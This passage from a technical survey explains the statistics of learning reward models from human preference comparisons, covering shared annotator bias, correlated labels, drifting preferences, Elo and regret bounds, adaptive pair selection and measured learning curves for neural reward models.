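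Im and Li use the early phase of training to bound the share of new comparisons that a model ranks wrongly. Their theorem covers Direct Preference Optimization and related losses after a limited number of steps. It assumes that prompt embeddings form two clusters on a sphere. The same two one-token answers are available for every prompt, and the correct choice depends on the cluster. With N comparisons and a concentration parameter κ that is higher for tighter clusters, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to

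1/2 − C ((2 + κ)/κ) √(log N / N),

where C is an unspecified constant. If the clusters are also far enough apart, the share of wrong rankings is at most a constant times e^(−dκ²/(5(2 + κ))), where d is the embedding dimension.

With κ = 0.5 and C = 1, the highest permitted flip rate is 0.19 for 2,000 comparisons and 0.46 for 200,000. For 600 comparisons, the formula gives no guarantee even with clean labels. At d = 512, the exponential factor is about 0.00004, but it rises to 0.47 if κ falls to 0.125, so the result depends heavily on how tight the clusters are.

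To test the theory, Im and Li simulated embeddings with 512 dimensions and trained linear models on 200, 600 or 2,000 comparisons, averaging over 100 runs. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. Accuracy stayed close to its clean level up to a higher flip rate when the dataset was larger or the clusters were tighter. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions about two behaviours, averaging over 10 runs. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate for the behaviour whose two clusters were further apart. These tests used random flips and simple choices, so they do not show that rankings of long responses are equally robust.

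### Errors that annotators share

Random label flips at a rate below 0.5 move a recorded probability towards 0.5 but never past it, whereas errors that annotators share can reverse a majority. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers working conditions that change annotators' choices. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people under such conditions, which change their probability of choosing A by δ, the recorded probability changes by fδ.

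Suppose 53 per cent of the population prefers A to B, but 30 per cent of the labels come from tired annotators who are 20 percentage points less likely than the others to choose A. The probability that a label favours A is then 0.47. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 labels and 0.005 with 10,000, so extra labels make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that most people prefer B. The bias of 0.06 exceeds the standard error after about 70 labels.

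If the shift occurs only on some prompts, shared features can spread the error to other prompts. For example, annotators who overlook false claims in long medical answers raise the fitted weight on length, which also affects the scores of other answers.

Xing explains why more labels of the same kind cannot separate a shared bias from the reward. In his model,

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × true score gap.

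The default includes any tendency that doesn't depend on the intended reward, such as a liking for familiar formats. Suppose A wins 75 per cent of comparisons, so its log odds are 1.10. With attention of 1, the true gap could be 1.10 with no default, or −0.90 with a default of 2. More labels only improve the estimate of the sum of the gap and the default. If annotators favour every concise response by a fixed amount, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels perfectly by adding that amount to the reward of each concise response, so a test of fit would not detect the bias.

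Low attention increases the number of labels an annotation project needs, even without a default. When the gap is small, the number needed to identify the better response with a given reliability is at least proportional to 1/(attention × gap)². Reducing attention from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the minimum by 100, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

Measurements other than the label, such as response time, can help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log odds of their choices varied sixfold between people, so for near-ties a label from the most sensitive person carried about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. A label contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits.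 Because the task had a known correct answer, it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how people judge text.

Xing also looked for signs of unequal attention in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. Inconsistencies around cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2 per cent of the weighted squared log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average (p = 0.008). The best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and noise accounted for part of that loss. Combining votes from different people and prompts could also cause such inconsistencies.

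### Several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how far errors can cancel when labels come from many sources. In each of K rounds, an algorithm produces a response, and M sources compare it with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over all rounds. Regret is the total amount by which the algorithm's ideal probability of beating the reference falls short of the best policy's.

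Ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward, their algorithm achieves regret of order

√(K/M) + ω

when the algorithm doesn't also have to learn how the environment responds. No method can guarantee better than the larger of the two terms. With K = 10,000 and ω = 20, the first term is 100 for one source and falls to 20 for 25 sources. Beyond that, the deviation is the larger term, and extra sources help little.

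A simple example shows why ω remains. One of two responses beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers at random, which is within its allowance. The labels contain no information about which response is better, so an algorithm picks the worse one in half the rounds on average and loses about ω/2, however many sources there are.

A systematic error of one percentage point in every round gives ω = K/100, so the worst-case regret grows in proportion to K. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the standard method, which treats the labels as unbiased, does much worse, with regret of order ω√K, or 2,000 in the example. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, because a biased label could do the most harm there. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee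 can fail if that limit is too low.

### Labels from the same annotator

The gain from extra sources in Shi and colleagues' bound relies on independent labels. In practice, an annotator's labels all reflect the same habits. If each annotator provides m labels and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of one label and n is the total number. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this formula for a single group of correlated judgements. The second factor is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

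With 500 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.02 between labels from the same annotator, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. For estimating a population average, 100,000 labels are then equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones. Spreading the same 100,000 labels over more annotators raises that number, because fewer labels per annotator lower the design effect.

| Annotators | Labels each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
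|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 10.98 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.98 | 33,600 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 1.98 | 50,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.18 | 84,700 |

If labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.02, the effective sample size with 200 annotators is at most 200/0.02 = 10,000, however many labels each provides. If every pair of labels in the dataset had this correlation, perhaps because one contractor trained all the annotators, the limit would be 1/0.02 = 50. Correlation across the whole dataset therefore acts like a shared bias.

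Correlation between an annotator's labels affects some of a reward model's weights more than others. An annotator who tends to choose the response on the left produces correlated labels, but this habit cancels out if the developer randomises the order of the responses. An annotator who favours long answers pushes the weight on length in the same direction with every label. The analyst can allow for this by summing each annotator's gradients before computing S in the sandwich covariance. Summing them treats annotators, rather than labels, as independent. The resulting clustered standard errors require annotator identifiers and many annotators.

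There is little evidence on the size of this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that clustering barely changed the standard errors on Chatbot Arena, with a median ratio of 1.000. However, it clustered by prompt, and prompts rarely recur there, so the result provides little evidence about annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that giving each annotator, rather than each pair, equal weight changed its category averages by less than one point. This suggests that prolific annotators did not distort those averages, but it does not measure correlation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls the size of such correlations in preference annotation an open question, so the value of 0.02 is only illustrative.

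### A second label or a new pair?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect one label on each of n pairs or m labels on each of n/m pairs. Averaging the votes of m independent annotators gives a more precise estimate of the population's preference on each pair, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows, but the budget then covers fewer pairs.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fit uses every vote, repeating labels and labelling new pairs give the same precision in large samples, provided both cover the same kinds of pairs. If the model is wrong, new pairs are better. In the earlier example with cited sources, label noise contributes 11.9/n to the variance of the weight, and the random choice of pairs contributes 7.1/n. Collecting three labels per pair leaves a third as many pairs, which triples the contribution from the choice of pairs and raises the total from 19.0/n to 33.2/n.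 *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, that under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than repeating labels when the budget is large enough.

Replacing several votes with their majority also exaggerates the fitted reward gap. If A wins each vote with probability 0.9, it wins a majority of three with probability 0.97, so the fitted gap rises from 2.20 to 3.55. For nearly equal responses, taking the majority discards about a quarter of the information in the three votes. Fitting the separate votes or their average avoids both problems.

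Repeated labels still help measure how much annotators disagree, but they can't be used to detect an error that all the annotators share. To detect shared errors, the developer needs a more reliable judgement, such as a careful expert check of a random sample. If the experts are right and the flips are random, checking 400 labels would estimate a flip rate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02. If the estimate were two standard errors too low or too high, the corrected gap in the first example would be 1.76 or 3.22, respectively, instead of 2.20.

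## What can be guaranteed when preferences change or comparisons are chosen adaptively?

If preferences keep changing, the error in the estimated rewards stops shrinking at a level that depends on how fast they change. Recent comparisons should then get more weight than old ones, so averaging all the iterates, which works well on stable data, makes the estimates worse. Even without a stable distribution, gradient descent can keep its total loss close to that of the best fixed reward, or make its predicted win rates right on average, whatever order the labels arrive in. When earlier labels determine which responses people compare next, the 1/√n rate can still hold if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the comparisons keep covering every direction that matters.

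### A constant step follows a moving target

Take the single pair with a true gap of 1.10 again, and let the gap rise by δ = 0.00001 with every comparison. After 100,000 comparisons it reaches 2.10, and A's chance of winning has gone from 75 to 89 per cent. With a constant step γ, the error of the estimated gap follows

e_k ≈ (1 − γh) e_(k−1) + γξ_k − δ,

where ξ_k is the label noise and h is the curvature, fixed at 0.1875 to keep the algebra linear. Each update removes a fraction γh of the error while the target moves ahead by δ. These effects balance when the estimate lags by δ/(γh). Label noise adds a variance of about γ/2, as it does on stable data, so

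mean-square error ≈ γ/2 + (δ/(γh))².

A larger step adds noise and a smaller one adds lag. The sum is lowest at γ = (4δ²/h²)^(1/3), or about 0.0022.

| Step size | Standard deviation from noise | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| 0.0022 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |

Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the error of 0.04, because older labels have almost no influence on the estimate. At the best step size, the estimate is as noisy as an exact fit to about 4,700 comparisons. The error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate δ, so preferences would have to drift eight times more slowly to halve it.

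The average of all iterates does far worse. After 100,000 comparisons the target has moved by 1, so the average lags by about 0.5. The usual formula for stable data gives a standard error of 0.007, so a confidence interval based on it would miss the current gap by a wide margin. Shrinking the step size also fails eventually. With steps of k^(−0.6), the latest iterate lags by about 0.05 after 100,000 comparisons and 0.2 after a million.

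Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound of the same form for any number of parameters. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared distance from the current minimiser after k steps is at most

(1 − μγ)^k × (initial squared distance) + γs²/μ + (Δ/(μγ))².

Here μ is the lowest curvature, s² bounds the variance of the gradient noise, and Δ bounds the root-mean-square movement of the minimiser per step. The minimiser can move randomly rather than in a steady direction. As with a fixed target, the theorem covers the logistic loss only if the weights stay within a bounded region. In the scalar example, the bound gives a step size of 0.0018 instead of 0.0022 because its noise term is twice the exact one, but the difference barely changes the error.

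Using the best long-run step size from the start is slow if the initial estimate is poor. Cutler and colleagues therefore start with a larger step size and repeatedly move it halfway towards the best one. Ignoring constants, this divides the main part of the waiting time by the logarithm of the ratio of initial to final squared error, which is about 6.6 if the example starts from zero. They also prove versions of these guarantees that hold with high probability, since an average over many hypothetical runs is of limited use when preferences drift only once.

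### Averages that forget

Iterates can still be averaged under drift if older ones count for less. Cutler and colleagues update a running average by giving each new iterate a weight of μγ/(2 − μγ), so the influence of old iterates decays exponentially. They use this average to bound the current excess loss, which requires a stronger assumption about how the whole loss function changes.

In the scalar example, this average is no more accurate than a well-tuned last iterate. It cuts the variance to a third but triples the lag. Tripling the step then restores both to their original values, so the lowest typical error is again 0.04. Averaging reduces noise without lasting harm to accuracy when the data are stable, but under drift it also makes the estimate more out of date.

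Another approach is to discount old labels in the loss. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for Direct Preference Optimization. They assume that a Bradley–Terry model holds at every time but that its reward changes, and they multiply the loss of a label that is a time steps old by w^a, with w below 1. Their bound on the shortfall in current expected reward is of order

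d √B n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and B is the total distance that the true weights travel. The developer must know a limit on B to choose w, and every time step must have a similar number of labels.

If B stays fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the usual rate. If preferences drift steadily, B grows in proportion to n and the bound increases, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, although the error in the scalar example only levels off.

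Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift. In one test, one reward model labelled the older comparisons and a different one labelled the newer ones. When the change came late and affected most labels, discounting raised accuracy on current preferences by up to about 20 percentage points, because it gives recent labels more weight. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20 per cent of the labels are current, but with w = 0.95 they have about 65 per cent of the weight. In another test, the labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting kept accuracy above 60 per cent, while the ordinary methods reached about 55 per cent. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help noticeably.

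Discounting older data loses information when preferences are stable. With w = 0.95 and 100 equal time steps, the weighted data carry about as much information as 39 steps of unweighted data. The method still matched ordinary training in a test without drift, perhaps because 10,000 comparisons were more than that task needed. None of these tests measures how quickly real annotators' preferences change, which a developer would need to know to choose w.

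### Regret bounds hold for any sequence

The drift results assume that preferences change slowly, or at least by a limited total amount. Regret bounds make no assumption about how the labels arise. For a sequence of losses f_1, …, f_n, where θ_k is the parameter in use before label k arrives,

regret = Σ f_k(θ_k) − min over θ of Σ f_k(θ).

If each loss is convex and no gradient is longer than G, gradient descent with a constant step γ has regret of at most D²/(2γ) + γG²n/2, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best fixed parameter. Like Bach's proof, the proof tracks the squared distance to that parameter, but it uses the actual labels instead of their expectation. With γ = D/(G√n), the bound is DG√n, so the average regret is at most DG/√n even if an opponent picks the labels.

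*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses a version with steps of D/(G√k), which doesn't require knowing n in advance. Its total regret is at most 1.5DG√n, where D is now the largest distance between two permitted parameters. For a single pair with the gap limited to between −5 and 5, the average regret after 100,000 comparisons is at most 0.047 nats.

Low regret means that a method's predictions have little more total loss than those of the best fixed reward. A method can achieve this without finding a reward that describes anyone's preferences. Suppose A wins every comparison in the first half of the data and B wins every one in the second half. The best fixed reward gap between A and B is zero, which gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A method that always predicts 0.5 has zero regret, even though its prediction is wrong for every comparison. A method that adapts to the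 switch can have negative regret.

Even with stable preferences, the estimated score gap can be far off when the excess loss is small. For a pair with a true gap of 1.10, an excess loss of 0.047 nats is compatible with an estimate about 0.7 too low. Regret is also almost uninformative about weights with low curvature, because they barely affect the loss.

Dynamic regret, a stricter measure, compares each loss with the lowest possible loss at that time. Cutler and colleagues cite a method whose dynamic regret is at most of order √(n(1 + C)), where C is the total movement of the minimiser. If the minimiser moves by δ at each step, C is δn, so the bound on average dynamic regret levels off at order √δ as n grows, instead of going to zero.

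### Why a wrong model can predict better

Elo updates ratings by online gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss, so regret bounds apply even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Tang and colleagues examined how wrong the model is in practice, using seven datasets of games and LLM Arena, a set of about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models.

They tested the Bradley–Terry model by splitting each dataset at random and fitting ratings to one half. They then fitted the model to the other half, adding both players' ratings from the first half as extra inputs for each game. If the model holds, these inputs add no predictive power. The test rejected the model on all eight datasets. The p-value was 0.001 for LLM Arena, where they constructed the extra inputs differently, and below 0.0001 for the rest.

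As the standard test is described in print, its two extra inputs should be useless even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The refitted ratings can already reproduce any multiple of the difference between the inputs, and their sum cannot help predict the winner because the procedure first puts the two players in random order. The very large test values may therefore have another cause, such as an incomplete fit of hundreds of thousands of ratings. This objection does not apply to LLM Arena, and Xing's analysis of a smaller set of Chatbot Arena votes also found inconsistencies beyond sampling noise.

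Tang and colleagues then compared how well different methods predict the next result. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The pairwise method predicts from past results between the same two players. The table shows each method's average logistic loss.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
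| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| LLM Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo beat Elo2k on five datasets. On Go and Chess, Elo2k did better than plain Elo but worse than TrueSkill, a refinement of Elo that also gives each player a single rating. Hearthstone was the only dataset where a richer model beat every single-rating method.

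The total loss of an online method is the best loss its model class could have achieved with hindsight, plus the regret. A richer class lowers the best achievable loss but raises the regret, because it has more parameters to learn. In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo did best when the games were spread over 1,000 players. Richer models could overtake it with 100 players, because each player had ten times as many games. Elo2k, one of the richer models, also deteriorated much more than Elo when players' strengths changed over time.

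The regret theorem describes this trade-off but doesn't predict its size, because Elo's actual regret must be far smaller than the theorem's bound. With ratings between −5 and 5, the bound on Elo's average regret is about 21 × √(players/games). That is 2.7 nats for the Chess data, which is four times the loss from always predicting 0.5, and 0.2 nats for LLM Arena.

All the methods perform almost equally well on LLM Arena, even though it has many votes per model. With that many votes, a test can detect a departure from the Bradley–Terry model that is too small to matter for prediction. The near tie is reassuring for leaderboards, which compare a few models many times. Reward models are fitted to comparisons between responses that each appear about once, so these results do not measure how poorly reward models fit their data.

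### Unbiased win rates without a stable distribution

A constant step does not generally give vanishing regret, because the iterates keep moving. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study a different guarantee that constant steps do provide. A sequence of iterates is in gradient equilibrium if the average of its gradients goes to zero. The identity behind the single pair's accurate average prediction holds for gradients in general:

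average gradient = (θ_1 − θ_(n+1)) / (γn).

The average gradient therefore goes to zero if and only if the iterates grow more slowly than n. The identity requires no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds even when labels drift, depend on each other or come from an opponent.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's result that Elo correctly predicts each player's average win rate therefore does not require fixed strengths. If a language model's rating starts at zero and is 2 after 1,000 votes, with a step of 0.1, its average predicted win rate differs from its actual win rate by exactly 2/(0.1 × 1,000), or 2 percentage points. If the rating is 2 after 10,000 votes, the difference is 0.2 percentage points. The guarantee also covers a response that wins every time, for which the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Its Elo rating grows only like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so its average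 predicted win rate still approaches 100 per cent.

A linear reward model with bounded features has a similar guarantee. A label that agrees with the current prediction increases the norm of the weight vector only slightly, because the prediction error shrinks as the score gap grows. The norm therefore grows no faster than √n, and the average gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. So if answer length is one of the features, the model cannot keep overestimating how often longer answers win.

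Neither low regret nor gradient equilibrium implies the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues run gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.2 on squared loss and random normal data. The average error goes to zero, but the average regret levels off, at about 0.056 according to the variance formula for constant steps. Conversely, predictions that each exceed the coming observation by one standard deviation of the data have the same squared loss as the best constant prediction, so their regret is zero even though every prediction is too high.

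Unbiasedness is also a weak property by itself. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time on weekdays and 10 per cent on weekends, and half the comparisons fall on each, a constant prediction of 50 per cent is unbiased but useless for deciding which of the two to show on a given day.

### When past labels decide the next comparison

Developers often generate new responses with the latest version of a language model and ask people to compare them. The pairs then depend on earlier labels, so the comparisons are no longer independent. This can bias an estimate even if every label is honest. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a developer compares them once, then a second time only if A wins. A's observed share of wins is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The average is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

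The total label error, however, has mean zero. It is the sum of each label minus its true probability of 0.5, which is −0.5 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. This total is a martingale, a running sum whose next change has mean zero given everything that has happened so far. The sum of label errors times feature differences is also a martingale, because the learner chooses each pair before seeing its label. The errors of different labels are then uncorrelated, so they cancel at the same rate as independent ones.

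With this, the part of Zhu and colleagues' proof that bounds the slope of the loss at the true weights still holds. The curvature must be handled separately. In the example, the estimate is biased because the number of comparisons depends on their results. An estimate is reliable only if the comparisons keep providing information about every relevant direction, and it is approximately normal only if the accumulated curvature also settles into a predictable pattern.

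Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, study a system that chooses among language models. Each model has its own weights, and its score for a prompt is linear in the prompt's features. In the first stage, the algorithm usually selects the model that looks best but sometimes explores at random. In the second, it selects the apparent best. They prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and with prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average shortfall in reward falls like 1/√n and the weights estimated from both stages' data are asymptotically normal. Random exploration in the first stage gives the algorithm enough information about models that initially look poor.

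Misspecification does more damage when comparisons are chosen adaptively than when the set of pairs is fixed. The label errors at the best-fitting reward average to zero only over a particular mix of comparisons, so their mean given the past may not be zero. In the earlier example about cited sources, the best-fitting weight was 0.79 for the original mix but 2.20 when the responses differed by only one source. A learner that gradually stopped generating pairs with a five-source difference would therefore shift the best-fitting weight from 0.79 to 2.20, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

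### Which comparisons should a learner choose?

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose pairs so that fitting the labels also improves the policy, as measured by expected true reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Let p be the probability that the first response in a pair is preferred. For small errors, the pair's contribution to the logistic gradient is p(1 − p) times the error in its score gap, while its contribution to the gradient of the policy's objective has no such factor. Ordinary sampling therefore gives too little influence to pairs in which one response is strongly preferred.

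Their theoretical sampler sometimes draws both responses from the current policy. At other times it draws one from a version of that policy tilted towards high estimated reward and the other from a version tilted towards low estimated reward. Together, the sampling probabilities and the weights in their loss multiply each pair's influence by a factor proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the unwanted factor. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.9 gets 2.8 times as much extra weight as a pair with a probability of 0.5. The two gradients then point in the same direction, apart from a second-order error.

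If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward is in the fitted class, the policy's shortfall in large samples is of order d/n, with a constant that doesn't depend on the particular reward. This theorem shows what a good sampling distribution looks like, but because it assumes the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, it doesn't account for dependence between successive rounds.

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a simplified version of the sampler matched the final reward of competing methods using about 40 per cent less annotation and computation. It also ended closer to the reference policy than ordinary sampling did. Generating a pair took 1.5 times as much computation on average. A reward model supplied all the labels under the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the tests matched the theory by design and did not include inconsistent annotators.

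Sampling from the current policy can also improve coverage without a special design. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of the target policy's variance to the sampling policy's variance in any feature direction. They prove that, in the worst case, learning from a fixed initial policy takes at least order C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. If the learner instead draws each new batch from its latest policy, the policy moves closer to the target, C falls, and the next batch is more informative. They report that this method takes order C log(1/ε) comparisons in total.

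That total cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε. A single label contains limited information however well the learner chooses the pair, so no method's error can fall faster than 1/√n in the long run. The learner still gains lastingly, because the large coverage factor C applies only at the start. For example, C is at most e^(2r) when the policies' parameters are a distance r apart, which is 403 at r = 3 and 2.7 at r = 0.5. If C equals these bounds and constants are ignored, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 4 million comparisons from the initial policy. A learner could instead use about 1,600 comparisons to get within 0.5, then about 27,000 from the improved policy.

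The analysis assumes exact Bradley–Terry labels and a target policy within the model class. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that spreads comparisons over the feature directions and converges in two rounds, without depending on C. Choosing pairs carefully in advance can thus provide much of the benefit of repeated adaptation.

### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who has never used a coding assistant may not know whether they prefer short answers or detailed ones. Their choices change as they gain experience, even if what suits them stays the same. Suppose that after k comparisons a person's estimate of the gap between two styles has a random error with standard deviation 1/√k, and that their labels follow this estimate. An early error affects many later labels, so the labels are correlated. In the single-pair example, averaging over all n labels raises the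 variance of the fitted gap from 5.33/n to about 7.33/n. The error in the fitted gap still shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but reaching a given accuracy takes more labels than it would if the person's estimate were exact from the start.

This calculation assumes that the person keeps experiencing both styles. Annotators do, because they read both responses, but users who see only the result of the option they choose may not. Suppose style A gives a good answer 80 per cent of the time and style B 60 per cent. Each user tries A once, keeps it if the answer is good, and otherwise uses B from then on. One user in five will settle on B, although A is better for everyone. Millions of further choices would show the same split. Exploration would inform these users as well as the learner. If the system showed A once more to everyone who had abandoned it, and they applied the same rule, the share choosing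 B would fall to 4 per cent.

Discounting old labels helps when early choices were uninformed, but it does not distinguish learning from a real change in taste, because both appear as a trend in the win rate. Son and colleagues take current preferences as the target and cite Carroll and colleagues, who describe several other possible targets.

The model's behaviour can also shape the preferences it is fitted to. Cutler and colleagues extend their tracking bounds to this case by following an equilibrium, a set of parameters that is optimal for the data produced when the model uses them. Suppose people would have a gap of 0.55 without the model, and every increase of 1 in the model's gap raises theirs by 0.5. Repeated refitting then converges to a gap of 1.10, half of which is the model's own effect. If people responded one for one, the gap would grow without limit. The theory requires the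 gradient's response to the model's parameters to be weaker than the lowest curvature μ. The tracking bounds then hold with μ reduced by the strength of that response. The error can therefore be larger when people adapt more to the model.

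## Do the rates describe neural reward models?

The classical rates apply to a neural reward model if training fits only the final linear layer. Developers usually train the whole network, for which the available theorems give no useful rate. In experiments, more comparisons steadily reduce the held-out loss on some tests but not on others. Better labels or a better pretrained model can help more than a larger dataset.

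### Which theorems apply to a network

Training a neural reward model differs from the classical setting in five ways. The table compares their effects when the developer trains every layer and when the developer trains only a linear head, the final layer that turns features into a score.

| | Training only a linear head | Training the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss | Convex, as in logistic regression | Not convex, with many equivalent minima |
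| Pretrained features | Act as fixed inputs | Change in response to the labels |
| Several passes over the data | Approach the exact fit | Can memorise individual labels |
| Adaptive optimiser | Covered if its preconditioner settles fast enough | Not covered |
| Early stopping | Leaves low-curvature weights near their starting values | Also limits how far the features change |

For a linear head on frozen features, Zhu and colleagues' bound for the exact fit, the Polyak–Juditsky theorem and the sandwich covariance all hold under their usual conditions, provided the features do not depend on the labels used to fit the head. If a developer fine-tunes the network on a set of comparisons, freezes it and then fits a head to the same comparisons, the features have already adapted to the errors in those labels, so the errors no longer cancel as the proofs require. Fitting the head to fresh comparisons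 avoids this problem.

Repeated passes also break an assumption of stochastic approximation, because the current weights depend on the label that the next step uses from the second pass on. For a linear head, this does little harm if comparisons far outnumber features, because further passes move the weights towards the exact fit, which has its own guarantees.

Sun and colleagues' rate assumes a fixed embedding, so it does not apply to networks with trainable features. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) comes closer to covering such networks, because its theorem allows rewards that are smooth nonlinear functions of d parameters. Zhu and colleagues' bound for such rewards contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. The term comes from an average of label errors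 multiplied by second derivatives of the score gap, which they replace with its largest possible value. Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that this average shrinks as comparisons accumulate, since the label errors have mean zero. They obtain an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where δ is again the permitted probability of failure.

The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, that the fitted loss is no higher than the loss at the true weights, and that all permitted weights lie in a small region. The proof ends in a quadratic inequality that both small and very large errors satisfy, so it needs the small region to rule out the large ones. The theorem therefore describes a fit that is already near the truth and does not show that training reaches such a fit.

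The bound is also uninformative if some direction in parameter space has no effect on the compared score gaps. Each comparison provides information about only one direction, so this must happen whenever parameters outnumber comparisons. A model with 8 billion parameters and 26 million comparisons has about 300 parameters per comparison. More data would not fix this for a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Doubling the query weights of an attention layer and halving its key weights changes no score, so comparisons never provide information about that direction.

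Chen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters. They started with 100 comparisons and collected 50 more trajectories, chosen to add information about the least-covered direction. Accuracy rose from 73 to 96 per cent, while random collection raised it to 77 per cent. The result supports choosing comparisons for coverage, but it does not test the bound on anything like a language model.

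A rate that does not depend on the number of parameters looks more promising. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the score is nearly linear in the change in weights, and the gradients at the starting point act as fixed features. Bach's first bound for averaged gradient descent then applies approximately. It shrinks like 1/√n and depends on how far the weights must move, not on how many there are. But the approximation fails if training changes the features substantially, which is often the reason for training the whole network.

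### What measured learning curves look like

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They used language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and made a single pass over the data. The table shows how the logistic loss on other datasets changed during training.

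| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deliberately flawed answers (3 datasets) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Judging answers with a known solution (6 datasets) | Improves on none | Falls weakly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all |
| Matching judgements by people or GPT-4 (3 datasets) | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

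Wang and colleagues describe the falling curves as power laws. A power law for the excess risk has the form

loss = floor + A n^(−b),

where classical theory suggests b = 1 in large samples and b = 1/2 for the slower guarantees. It is hard to tell these apart from the loss alone. Suppose the floor is 0.50 and the loss after one million comparisons is 0.60. After 15 million, the loss would be 0.507 with b = 1 and 0.526 with b = 1/2. A slightly different floor could account for the difference.

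The theorems also concern new pairs from the training distribution, whereas these tests use pairs from other distributions. Getting closer to the best fit for StackExchange can increase the loss on another population. Suppose StackExchange voters prefer the shorter of two answers 80 per cent of the time, but users of a chatbot prefer it only 40 per cent of the time. As the predicted probability that the shorter answer is preferred rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss on StackExchange falls from 0.69 to 0.50, while the loss on the chatbot users rises from 0.69 to 1.05.

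Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such a conflict. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right 82 per cent of the time when voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57 per cent when voters had chosen the shorter one. With more comparisons, the first figure stayed roughly constant and the second grew logarithmically. As the models relied less on length, they agreed less with evaluators who favour long answers.

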